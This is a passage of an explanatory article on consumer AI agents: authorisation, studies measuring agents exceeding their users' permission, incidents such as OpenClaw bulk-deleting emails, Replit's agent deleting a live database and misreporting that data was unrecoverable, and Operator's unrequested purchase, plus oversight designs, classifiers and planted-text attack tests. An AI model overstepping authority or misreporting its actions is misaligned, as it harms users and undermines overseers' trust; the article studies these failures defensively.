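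If the small model takes 0.3 seconds, the large one 1 second and the expert 0.6 seconds, and the two models agree 90% of the time, the wait averages 1.06 seconds. Using only the large model would take 1.6 seconds.

The team warned that these early calls must have no harmful side effects or must be idempotent, meaning that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. Switching on a lamp is idempotent, but switching on the wrong one may still wake someone, so guessing is much safer for lookups.

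The team wanted Alexa+ to carry out simple commands every time, and it doesn't use a large language model for "Alexa, stop". One former manager had told Goldman that Amazon would need to run the old and new technology side by side for a while, and that executives had rejected the idea. The finished system combines several language models with simpler models, so the manager was partly right.

### Alarms and coffee

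Alexa+ still had trouble with simple commands when early users received it in 2025. Tangermann gives examples in *Amazon’s New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess*. When Kevin Roose, a host of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, told Alexa+ to cancel an alarm, a command Roose had given perhaps a thousand times, it didn't respond. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, a reviewer at The Verge, sometimes waited up to 15 seconds for a response.

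The old Alexa had been able to cancel alarms for years, so either the new system couldn't use that action properly or something failed along the way. The problem with Pattison Tuohy's coffee maker is harder to explain. Alexa+ said it couldn't make coffee, although a smart Bosch machine was connected to it. The model may have overlooked the machine, or the connection may not have included an action for brewing coffee. The 15-second waits were a speed problem, which Pattison Tuohy partly blamed on underpowered hardware.

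These reports are more than a year old. The models and Amazon's software may have improved since then, so the reports are poor evidence of how Alexa+ performs in late 2026.

### What outsiders can and can't tell

Each of the three causes affects the overall success rate. Let $A$ be the share of requests for which a suitable action exists. Let $M$ be the share of those for which the model chooses that action and fills it in correctly, and $S$ the share of those correct calls that the service completes in time. Then

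$$P(\text{success})=A\times M\times S$$

An assistant that succeeds 75% of the time, which is within the range reported for Siri in 2025, could be failing for different reasons. The model could be perfect, but a quarter of the requests could have no suitable action. Or every action could exist and work, but the model could choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Or the chances that a suitable action exists, that the model chooses it, and that it works could each be about 91%, which multiply to about 75%. A better model would completely fix only the second case, and the overall success rate doesn't show which case applies.

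Apple and Amazon can tell these faults apart because their logs can record the words the system recognised, the actions available, the call the model made, the result, and the time each step took. Outsiders have to rely on whether a fault comes and goes, and on comparisons such as the old and new Siri opening the same garage door.

Most benchmarks of tool use measure only $M$, since they supply working tools. Their scores can rise quickly without helping someone whose dentist has no action for Siri to call. Assistants speak more reliably than they act partly for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. A company can make its assistant talk well largely by itself, but to make it act, it needs thousands of other companies to offer working actions and maintain them.

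One of podfeet's complaints has a different cause. Siri usually creates a reminder on request, but sometimes it requires podfeet to unlock the iPhone first, even though the Apple Watch that received the request is already unlocked. Siri can create the reminder and has apparently interpreted the request correctly, but a permission rule blocks it.

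## Acting within what the user allowed

When Siri wouldn't create a reminder until podfeet unlocked the phone, a permission rule blocked something the owner plainly wanted. The opposite failure, where an assistant flawlessly carries out an action its user never agreed to, is usually worse.

Suppose Joanne asks her assistant to find out what three clinics charge for a check-up. If it misreads a price, it has done the task badly. If it gets all three prices right and then books the cheapest clinic, it has done something she didn't authorise. One way to tell these failures apart is to imagine the same action done perfectly. Reading every price correctly would fix the first failure, but Joanne still wouldn't have authorised the booking, however well the assistant made it. A more accurate model will therefore misread fewer prices, but it may make just as many unrequested bookings.

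### Express, implied and exceeded authorisation

Authorisation is express if the user's words cover the action, either in the request or in a standing instruction. It is implied if the user didn't mention the action but the request obviously requires it. If Joanne says "Book me a check-up", she implicitly authorises the assistant to give the clinic her name, because no clinic could book her without it. An assistant exceeds its authorisation if it takes any action that the user has neither expressly nor implicitly authorised, whether or not harm follows.

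| Request | What the assistant does | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cheapest eggs I can have delivered | Compares prices, including delivery | Express |
| Find the cheapest eggs I can have delivered | Buys them | Exceeded |
| Suggest which emails I could delete | Deletes them | Exceeded, even if they were all junk |
| Book the dentist for Tuesday | Gives the clinic her name and number | Implied |
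| Book the dentist for Tuesday | Books Wednesday because Tuesday is full | Depends on what else she said |

Joanne's card for the dental call says to take the earliest available morning if someone else has the Tuesday slot. If she passes that on to her assistant, the assistant has express permission to book Wednesday at 8:30. If she says "some time this week, ideally Tuesday", the permission is implied. If she says only "Tuesday", the assistant should tell her that Tuesday is full.

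A good human secretary might book Wednesday anyway, and Joanne might be grateful. But the secretary knows Joanne's diary and can cancel if she objects. Joanne is more likely to have agreed to an action that can be undone, though that doesn't make it authorised. A non-refundable deposit would make her agreement much less likely.

Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, set out more detailed rules for grading assistants. They work for Wajo, which sells an assistant called Fo. Under their rules, a spending limit applies to the total, including fees, and two purchases that are each below the limit can together exceed it. Permission to book a table covers contacting the restaurant, but not contacting a friend who might like to come. Other people in a group conversation can't give permission on the user's behalf. Text on a web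 page or in somebody else's email doesn't count as permission either, which is important because text that an agent reads during a task may redirect it.

Permission can also change during a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company that lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

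An agent can exceed what the user allowed just by reading data. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's goals. In one, the agent called an airport without being asked. In another, it read the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget, which intruded on the user's privacy even though it changed no records.

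It can still be hard to tell what a user has allowed. Wajo's post *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), which accompanies the paper, cites a press report about a rival assistant, Instinct. A user asked Instinct to cancel two event bookings, and it took a login code from his Gmail to get into the site. Few people who let an assistant read their email expect it to use their login codes, though one could argue that he had implicitly allowed it, since he had connected his email and cancelling may have required logging in. Instinct also told him it had used a saved session, which hid the step he might have objected to.

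Vague requests leave the limits even less clear. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a test case in which a coding agent, asked to clean up, deleted the only copy of a file of passwords and keys. The request authorised some deletion but didn't specify what to delete.

### Overstepping in a fifth of runs

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often agents exceed their authorisation. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond a user's instruction. They expanded these into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, shopping and healthcare, by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of temptation.

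Each task has what they call an authorisation contract:

$$\mathcal{A}=(I,\mathcal{C},\mathcal{O})$$

Here $I$ is the user's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ lists the results that count as completing it, and $\mathcal{O}$ lists particular actions the instruction doesn't allow. A run completes the task if it achieves at least one result in $\mathcal{C}$, and exceeds its authorisation if it includes at least one action in $\mathcal{O}$. A run can do both. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts some of the user's sensitive code there, under the user's name, and then reports the correct fix.

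The test software didn't block the actions in $\mathcal{O}$, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to. The agent could always complete the task without these actions. It could also ask a simulated user, who refused any forbidden action it proposed but never warned it unprompted.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in three scaffolds: OpenHands, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. They tested each model at both a low and a high reasoning setting. They ran all 286 tasks in each of the 24 combinations, for a total of 6,864 runs.

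| | Stayed within authorisation | Exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 74.6% | 17.6% |
| Didn't complete it | 6.3% | 1.5% |

The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations and did not correlate with how many tasks the agents completed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both completed about 95% of tasks, but Sol overstepped in 15.4% of runs and GLM in 23.7%.

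The researchers write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them. That is true only of tasks like those in the study, which came from known failures and put pressure on the agent to overstep, such as a vague instruction or a forbidden shortcut that was quicker than the permitted route. The rate on ordinary errands is probably lower, but nobody has measured it. But the study counted only the actions listed in $\mathcal{O}$, so it may have missed other oversteps.

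Most of these pressures did not come from an attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents went beyond what the user allowed in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted malicious text for them to read. Defending agents against attackers would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each combination. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, the figure would have been about 47%. Agents therefore tend to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. A user could learn which requests are risky with a particular assistant, but only after it had overstepped.

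### What went with a lower rate

More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. The scaffold mattered for some models. Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's scaffold and 18.9% with Anthropic's.

The most promising sign was that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they asked the user something before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. But the agents chose when to ask, so the study doesn't show that asking caused the difference. More cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less.

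The timing of the questions also matters. The agent both overstepped and asked the user something in 313 runs, but in 214 of these it asked only after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. The agent asked before any overstep in 2,034 runs and later overstepped in 99 of them, or about 5%. This figure overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that asks late in a run has already passed many chances to overstep. Still, the result fits the common-sense view that an agent should ask before it acts.

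### A company tests its own assistant

An assistant that asked about everything would never overstep, but it would be useless. Olieslagers and colleagues therefore paired each trap with a control in which acting is right. In one trap, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they haven't approved, and the assistant should ask before sending it. In the control, the user says yes, and the assistant must send it.

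The assistants worked in a simulated world where businesses and people had their own websites, inboxes and phone lines. The researchers measured completion with 104 errands and trust with 60 traps, and ran each one three times. An assistant kept the user's trust if it did nothing the user hadn't agreed to, such as leaking private details, and made no unsupported claims. The second condition makes trust here broader than authorisation.

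| System | Errands completed | Traps passed | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, basic instructions | 64% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic instructions | 51% | 72% | 94% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, basic instructions | 50% | 59% | 95% |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% |

Fo did best on both errands and traps, but its makers wrote the traps, the guardrails and the marking rules. OpenClaw, a free open-source assistant, also had fewer tools. The researchers did publish less flattering results. Fo passed slightly fewer controls than the three models with basic instructions, and the guardrails' six-point gain on the traps could be due to chance.

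The researchers' description of the transcripts is more informative than the ranking. With its guardrails on, Fo still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, but a guardrail held them until the user answered. The guardrails stopped many of the model's mistakes from reaching anyone, but didn't improve its judgement of what the user wanted.

### When an instruction fails

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. It began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot in which she types "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" while the commands keep running. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

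The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue thinks her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation and lost her instruction in the process. But she isn't certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and wondered if she had missed one.

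IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that when Yue confronted the agent, it replied, "I violated it. You're right to be upset". The reply is weak evidence that the agent still had the instruction, because a language model is likely to apologise when someone accuses it of breaking a rule, whatever the cause. If Yue's explanation is right, a written instruction protects the user only while it remains in the text the model reads, and a successful small test doesn't show how long it will stay there.

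In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that it had panicked and had ignored an instruction not to proceed without approval. The agent's claim that it panicked is no better evidence than the apology to Yue. The agent also said that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

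The agent could still change the live database during the freeze, so the freeze was only a request. Replit responded in part by automatically separating development databases from live ones. This protects the live data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used websites, made an unauthorised purchase in 2025. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, but it bought some for $31.43. In his article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol* (2025), Fowler says he had logged Operator in to grocery services so that it could search them. This also gave it access to the credit cards saved there.

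Operator also did the task badly. The eggs themselves cost $13.19, more than twice the price on another site (which had a $20 minimum order), and it misreported the total as $19.68. But the purchase would have been unauthorised even if Operator had chosen the cheapest eggs and reported the total correctly.

Fowler hadn't told Operator not to buy anything, and shouldn't have needed to. OpenAI already required Operator to get the user's approval before any purchase, but acknowledged that it occasionally failed to do so. The safeguard seems to have depended on the model recognising when it needed permission, which it failed to do in this case.

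More recent assistants still make this mistake. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, cites a *Forbes* report from August that Instinct booked a restaurant table for an investor who had only asked which were available. He had to pay a $200 cancellation fee.

Detailed instructions still seem to help. In the Wajo tests, Fo without guardrails had the same tools and access to the same facts as the three models with basic instructions, but its scaffold included more detailed instructions. It passed 88% of the traps, compared with 59% to 75% for those models. The improvement is worthwhile, but it isn't enough to protect an inbox or a live database.

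### Who answers for a mistaken action

The shop that sold Fowler the eggs received an ordinary order from a customer's account, with a valid card, so it probably had a contract under US law.

The federal E-SIGN Act, which OpenJurist reproduces, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing the action at the time. The definition long predates today's AI assistants but describes them well. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. West Virginia's version, in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. A buyer therefore can't escape a purchase merely because software made it.

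Under E-SIGN, the agent's action must also be "legally attributable" to the person it binds. The law firm Proskauer notes that UETA's official comments treat such a program as a tool and generally hold its user responsible. An employee who exceeds their authority may be personally liable, but software can't be, because it isn't a legal person. The user could try to recover the money from the assistant's developer, but Proskauer expects courts to look first at the developer's terms of service, which often disclaim responsibility.

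The user could counter that the contract reflects the developer's intentions, which may differ from the user's own. UETA's comments say that the intention behind an automated contract comes from the "programming and use of the machine", and the developer does most of the programming. Proskauer gives the example of an assistant that favours a shop its developer has a deal with, even when another shop is cheaper.

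UETA also lets people undo some errors. The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* covers mistakes people make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose Joanne orders twelve toothbrushes from an automated shop when she meant to order two, and the shop gives her no chance to correct the number. She can cancel the order if she tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and hasn't used them. The shop can't remove this right through its terms.

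If her own assistant enters the twelve, the statute doesn't make clear whether she made the error. The statute fits the egg order even less well, because Operator may have made no mistake in entering it. If the rule doesn't apply, the outcome depends on the contract and on other law, including the general law of mistake.

Courts have more often dealt with what a company's own chatbot told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

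In that case, the chatbot only gave wrong information, and the passenger bought the ticket himself. The small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts. But its reasoning, that whoever puts a chatbot to work is responsible for it, could hurt consumers. If a court applied that reasoning to a personal assistant, Joanne might be responsible to the shop, whatever claim she had against the developer.

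Lawmakers have also begun to address developers. According to Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, California law now prevents companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Someone who has lost money must still show that the company is liable. The US senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal law against hacking to anyone who builds or runs an agent that recklessly causes damage.

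An agent may need permission from others besides the user. In October 2026, large financial institutions reported that personal agents were operating inside customers' online accounts. In one case, an agent called a bank to file a complaint that nobody had authorised. The head of JPMorgan Chase said the bank wouldn't let in outside agents it hadn't vetted, and the White House adviser David Sacks replied that customers had shared their data willingly. Joanne can let her assistant use her account, but her bank may still refuse to deal with the assistant.

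## Approval, limits and undo: overseeing an assistant that acts

Joanne would rather prevent a mistaken booking, or at least be able to reverse it, whoever is liable for it. Oversight is how people approve, limit, watch, stop or reverse what an assistant does. These forms of oversight work at different times, and each catches errors that the others miss.

| Form | When it works | What it catches | What it misses |
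|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and spending limits | Before the task | Whole kinds of action, such as any email or any purchase above $50 | A wrong choice within the limits |
| Approval | Just before an action | A wrong day, price or recipient, if the user notices it | Whatever the user doesn't notice, and anything the assistant forgot to do |
| Watching and stopping | During the task | A task that is slowly going wrong | Single quick actions, such as a payment |
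| Logs and reversal | Afterwards | Errors that come to light later | Harm that nobody can undo, and errors that nobody looks for |

### Limits set beforehand

A limit is strongest when software outside the model enforces it. With read-only access, OpenClaw couldn't have deleted Summer Yue's emails, even if it had lost her instruction to wait.

The main consumer assistants offer limits of this kind. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the September launch announcement for its personal agent, explains that users choose which apps Muse connects to and whether it can only read their email or also send it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for connected apps. At the strictest, ChatGPT asks before reading anything. At the second, it reads freely but asks before making changes, and at the third it also makes low-risk changes without asking. The fourth allows every action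 the app supports. Users can't make this the default for a whole account, though they may be able to choose it for a single app.

Vogel argues that permission to read an inbox shouldn't automatically include permission to send from it. Withdrawing permission needs care too. OpenAI warns that changing an app's permission level doesn't disconnect the app, and Vogel cites a report that a tester of Instinct received a summary of her inbox hours after she disconnected her account.

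A limit doesn't stop an assistant from making mistakes within it. An assistant with a $50 spending limit can still buy the wrong eggs, but it can't lose more than $50 on them. Muse's payment service makes a one-time card for each purchase, which hides the user's real card details and prevents the shop from charging the card again.

### Approval, stopping and logs

Meta has Muse check with the user before it sends an email or buys something. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released on November 13 for agents that shop, requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves with something like a fingerprint, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). The fingerprint confirms who approved the purchase, but not whether they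 read the list of items.

The agents that use this wallet are dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as always-on. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2, gives an example of a sensible division of work. On its own, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy, but it starts a refund request only once the user approves. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, business agents need human approval by default for every action that can write data, though an agent's author can change this.

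Software can also approve actions. Muse shares its machine with a second agent, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet and asks the user when necessary. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise lists a separate check before dots act, along with rules that users write.

Watching works best for slow tasks. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the user can see the browser Muse works in. But someone who sees a wrong purchase going through will probably be too late to stop it, and few people will watch a long task from start to finish. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. (The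 median was about 45 seconds.)

An agent may carry on after the user types "stop", as OpenClaw did, because the model receives the message only as more text, and at the next round of the loop at the earliest. A proper stop control ends the loop itself, so that the scaffold runs no more tool calls. This doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so Joanne may have flights but no hotel.

After the task, the user needs a record of what the assistant did. Meta gives users a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. For its ChatGPT agent, OpenAI keeps the browsing history and screenshots in the conversation until the user deletes them. These records are more useful than the agent's own account, because agents sometimes report changes they never made.

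A mistake can be undone only if someone notices it in time. Vogel cites a public record, compiled by the security firm Manifold, of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. Incidents that reach a public record are probably not typical, but after 70 days many shops would no longer accept a return. In a simulated crisis that Vogel's organisation ran for executives, the logs lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what the agent had done.

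### When asking is worth it

If the user hasn't authorised an action, the assistant has to ask. It is harder to decide when it should double-check an action that it does have permission for. Let $q$ be the chance that the action is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, $d$ the chance that the user notices the error when asked, and $c$ the cost of interrupting her. Asking pays if

$$q\times L\times d>c$$

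Suppose Joanne has told her assistant to book a hotel, and it is about to pay $400 for a room she can't cancel. If 3% of such bookings are wrong, the expected loss is $12. Asking her first prevents that loss only when she notices the mistake. If she notices half the time, asking saves $6 on average. Answering takes 45 seconds of her time, which costs $0.50 at $40 an hour, so the assistant should ask.

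Suppose that months of tapping "approve" have lowered $d$ to 0.03. Asking is then worth only $0.36, which is less than it costs. At these prices, asking breaks even when $d$ is about 0.04.

The assistant can often work out $L$ from the price and the refund terms. It should estimate $q$ from the error rate on earlier actions of the same kind rather than from its own confidence, because agents are poor at telling their successes from their failures. The remaining quantities, $d$ and $c$, depend on the user.

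### How often people notice

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure alone doesn't establish this, because a user who read every request carefully would also approve 97% of them if 97% were fine.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It never ran the command, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% once testers had answered 50 or more requests.

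Applied to the $400 room, those rates give the following values for asking.

| Chance of noticing | Basis | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Assumed | $6.00 |
| 17% | Testers early in a session | $2.04 |
| 13.6% | All testers | $1.63 |
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more requests | $0.60 |
| 3% | Assumed | $0.36 |

Asking about the room is still worthwhile at the lowest rate in the experiment, but only barely. Joanne would probably do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. A computer command is also harder to read than "pay $400". Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used the experiment to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the early and late requests came from the same kind of people doing the same kind of work.

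The rule doesn't account for that drop because it treats each question as if it were the only one. Suppose an assistant takes 100 actions for Joanne in a week. Five of them put $400 each at risk, the other 95 put $2 each at risk, and 3% of both kinds are wrong. If the assistant asks about all 100 and her chance of noticing an error falls to 5%, her answers prevent an expected loss of $3.29, and the interruptions cost her $50. If it asks only about the five expensive actions and her chance of noticing stays at 17%, her answers prevent an expected loss of $10.20, and the interruptions cost $2.50. Asking about fewer actions can therefore prevent more loss, as it does here even before subtracting the cost of the interruptions.

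What people review seems to matter as well. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans it presented for approval before starting work. This suggests that people read the plans, though the 39% isn't a rate of errors caught, since they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Joanne might likewise get more out of reviewing one itinerary than answering twenty separate questions about it.

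### Supervision with experience

As people get used to an agent, they approve fewer of its actions beforehand and interrupt it more often. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that newer users of Claude Code let it work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, user interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is a stretch of work between one stop and the next.

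Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the study how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

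Interrupting an agent is also a better safeguard for programming than for shopping or email. A programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. Stopping an assistant that has just sent an embarrassing email doesn't help much.

The agent can also stop on its own to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval of an action in only 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

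### What an interruption costs

Nobody seems to have measured $c$ directly, but people take steps to avoid it. Claude Code originally asked by default before writing any file or running any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A later Anthropic article reports that by the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off altogether, and almost half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking.

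Asking too many questions can therefore protect users less than asking a few, because annoyed users may turn them all off. The company also found that business customers who adopted the automatic check submitted about 25% more code changes, but these customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway.

When an assistant pauses an errand to ask a question, the delay can matter more than the seconds the user spends answering. If Joanne's assistant asks about the hotel at midnight and she replies at breakfast, the room may be gone. An assistant could reduce these delays by asking about likely choices at the start, such as what to do if Tuesday is full.

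### Showing the actual change

A user can read an approval request carefully and still not approve what the assistant actually does. Suppose the assistant writes, "I've found you a morning check-up at Brightwater Dental. Shall I book it?" Joanne says yes, and the tool call books Tuesday at 1:00 pm. The model wrote both the sentence and the call, but nothing ensures that they match. Joanne agreed to the morning appointment described in the sentence, but the scaffold ran the call. She has less reason to check further when the sentence reads well.

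The approval request should therefore come from the pending call itself. Ordinary software can take the arguments and show what will change:

| | Brightwater Dental's diary |
|---|---|
| Now | No appointment for Joanne Mitchell |
| If you approve | **Tuesday, 1:00 pm**, Joanne Mitchell |

Joanne can only do mornings, so she has a good chance of spotting the error. The scaffold should then run exactly the call she approved, and ask for approval again if any value changes, such as the price. ChatGPT's approval cards describe the app and the proposed action, and OpenAI advises users to check both, as well as the account, before approving.

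This is harder with an agent that operates a website by clicking, because its next action may be just a click at a certain point on the screen. The user then needs to see the checkout page with the items and the total. A telephone call has no screen, but software could put the arguments into a fixed sentence and have the voice read it out, or send them in a text message.

An approval request has to show the exact action, but it also has to be easy to understand and rare enough that people read it. Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command word for word, and most still approved it. Even an accurate card won't show what the assistant left out. Mei Patel's agent corrected the address in her profile but not on her two orders, and a card for the profile change would have been accurate. To catch the omission, she would have needed a list of everything she had asked for beside a list of everything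 that had changed.

### Making mistakes reversible

An assistant can also reduce $L$, by choosing actions that someone can undo. It can save an email as a draft, move files to a bin, hold a slot at the clinic for ten minutes or pay slightly more for a room with free cancellation. Let $u$ be the chance that somebody discovers the error in time, and $R$ the cost of reversing it. The expected loss from a wrong action is then

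$$L'=(1-u)L+uR$$

If Joanne's $400 room has free cancellation, she has an 80% chance of discovering a mistake in time, and cancelling is $10 worth of trouble, then the expected loss from a mistaken booking falls from $400 to $88. Asking her first is worth $1.32 if she notices half of all errors when asked, but only $0.13 if she notices 5%. The assistant could reasonably book the room without asking, then tell her plainly what it booked and how to cancel.

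The main assistants already offer some protection of this kind for purchases. Muse's payment service covers no-fee returns and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. With OpenAI, the user's existing card protections still apply to eligible disputes. These arrangements get money back, but they can't recover a slot that another patient has taken or, as Vogel points out, undo an intimate disclosure. Once the recipient reads a message with something private in it, $u$ is close to zero, so asking first is worthwhile even when $q$ is small.

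### Frequent approval or automatic checks

People who favour frequent approval can argue that only the user knows what she wants. Paying $400 for a hotel is ordinary, and no program can recognise it as a mistake if Joanne never mentioned that her sister had offered her a bed. In the large study of overstepping, asking the user something first was also associated with fewer oversteps.

The strongest objection to approval requests is that people stop reading them. A request that 95% of tired users approve without noticing the danger adds little protection, and the company that built the agent can use their approval as an excuse.

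In Claude Code's auto mode, a second program, called a classifier, automatically checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. Anthropic ran the classifier on the same dangerous commands that the testers in the experiment saw, and it blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%.

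Human review would have added almost nothing to the classifier. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. The testers would have refused about 16 if they had refused these as often as the others, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently hard for people too.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

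Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with planted attacks and reported the ones that worked. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted text succeeded in auto mode. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

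The strongest objection to relying on such a check is that it looks for actions that would be dangerous for anyone, and a dental appointment on Tuesday at 1:00 pm is wrong only for Joanne. The check can also compare an action with the request. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee wanted read-only access to billing, Claude tried to set up a role with full administrative control, and the classifier flagged the mismatch. It could catch the dental booking in the same way if "only mornings" were still in the text it received, but not if Joanne had never stated that preference. When the check misses a dangerous action, there may be no person reviewing what the assistant does.

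These arguments conflict less for errands than for programming. A programmer may face hundreds of approval requests in a day, most of them for harmless commands, and can hardly read them all. Joanne's twenty-step trip has only about three actions that change anything. Asking her about those three actions costs perhaps $1.50 and is unlikely to make her stop paying attention, while an automatic check can cover all twenty steps.

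An assistant that asks for approval only before irreversible actions could ask rarely. Anthropic's autonomy study sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents built on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask about once every 125 calls. The share may well be higher for a personal assistant, since about half of the sample was software engineering. The figure also depends on Claude's classification of the calls.

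The companies are moving towards asking users fewer questions. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI requires approval for every purchase today, but Steele reports that the eventual goal is to give agents more control. Under the asking rule, it would make sense to drop approval first for cheap purchases that the user can return.

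### Reviewed assistance and unattended automation

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether anyone checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews and approves the output first, from automation, where the agent's output is the final action. They argue that programming assistants could spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their output. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

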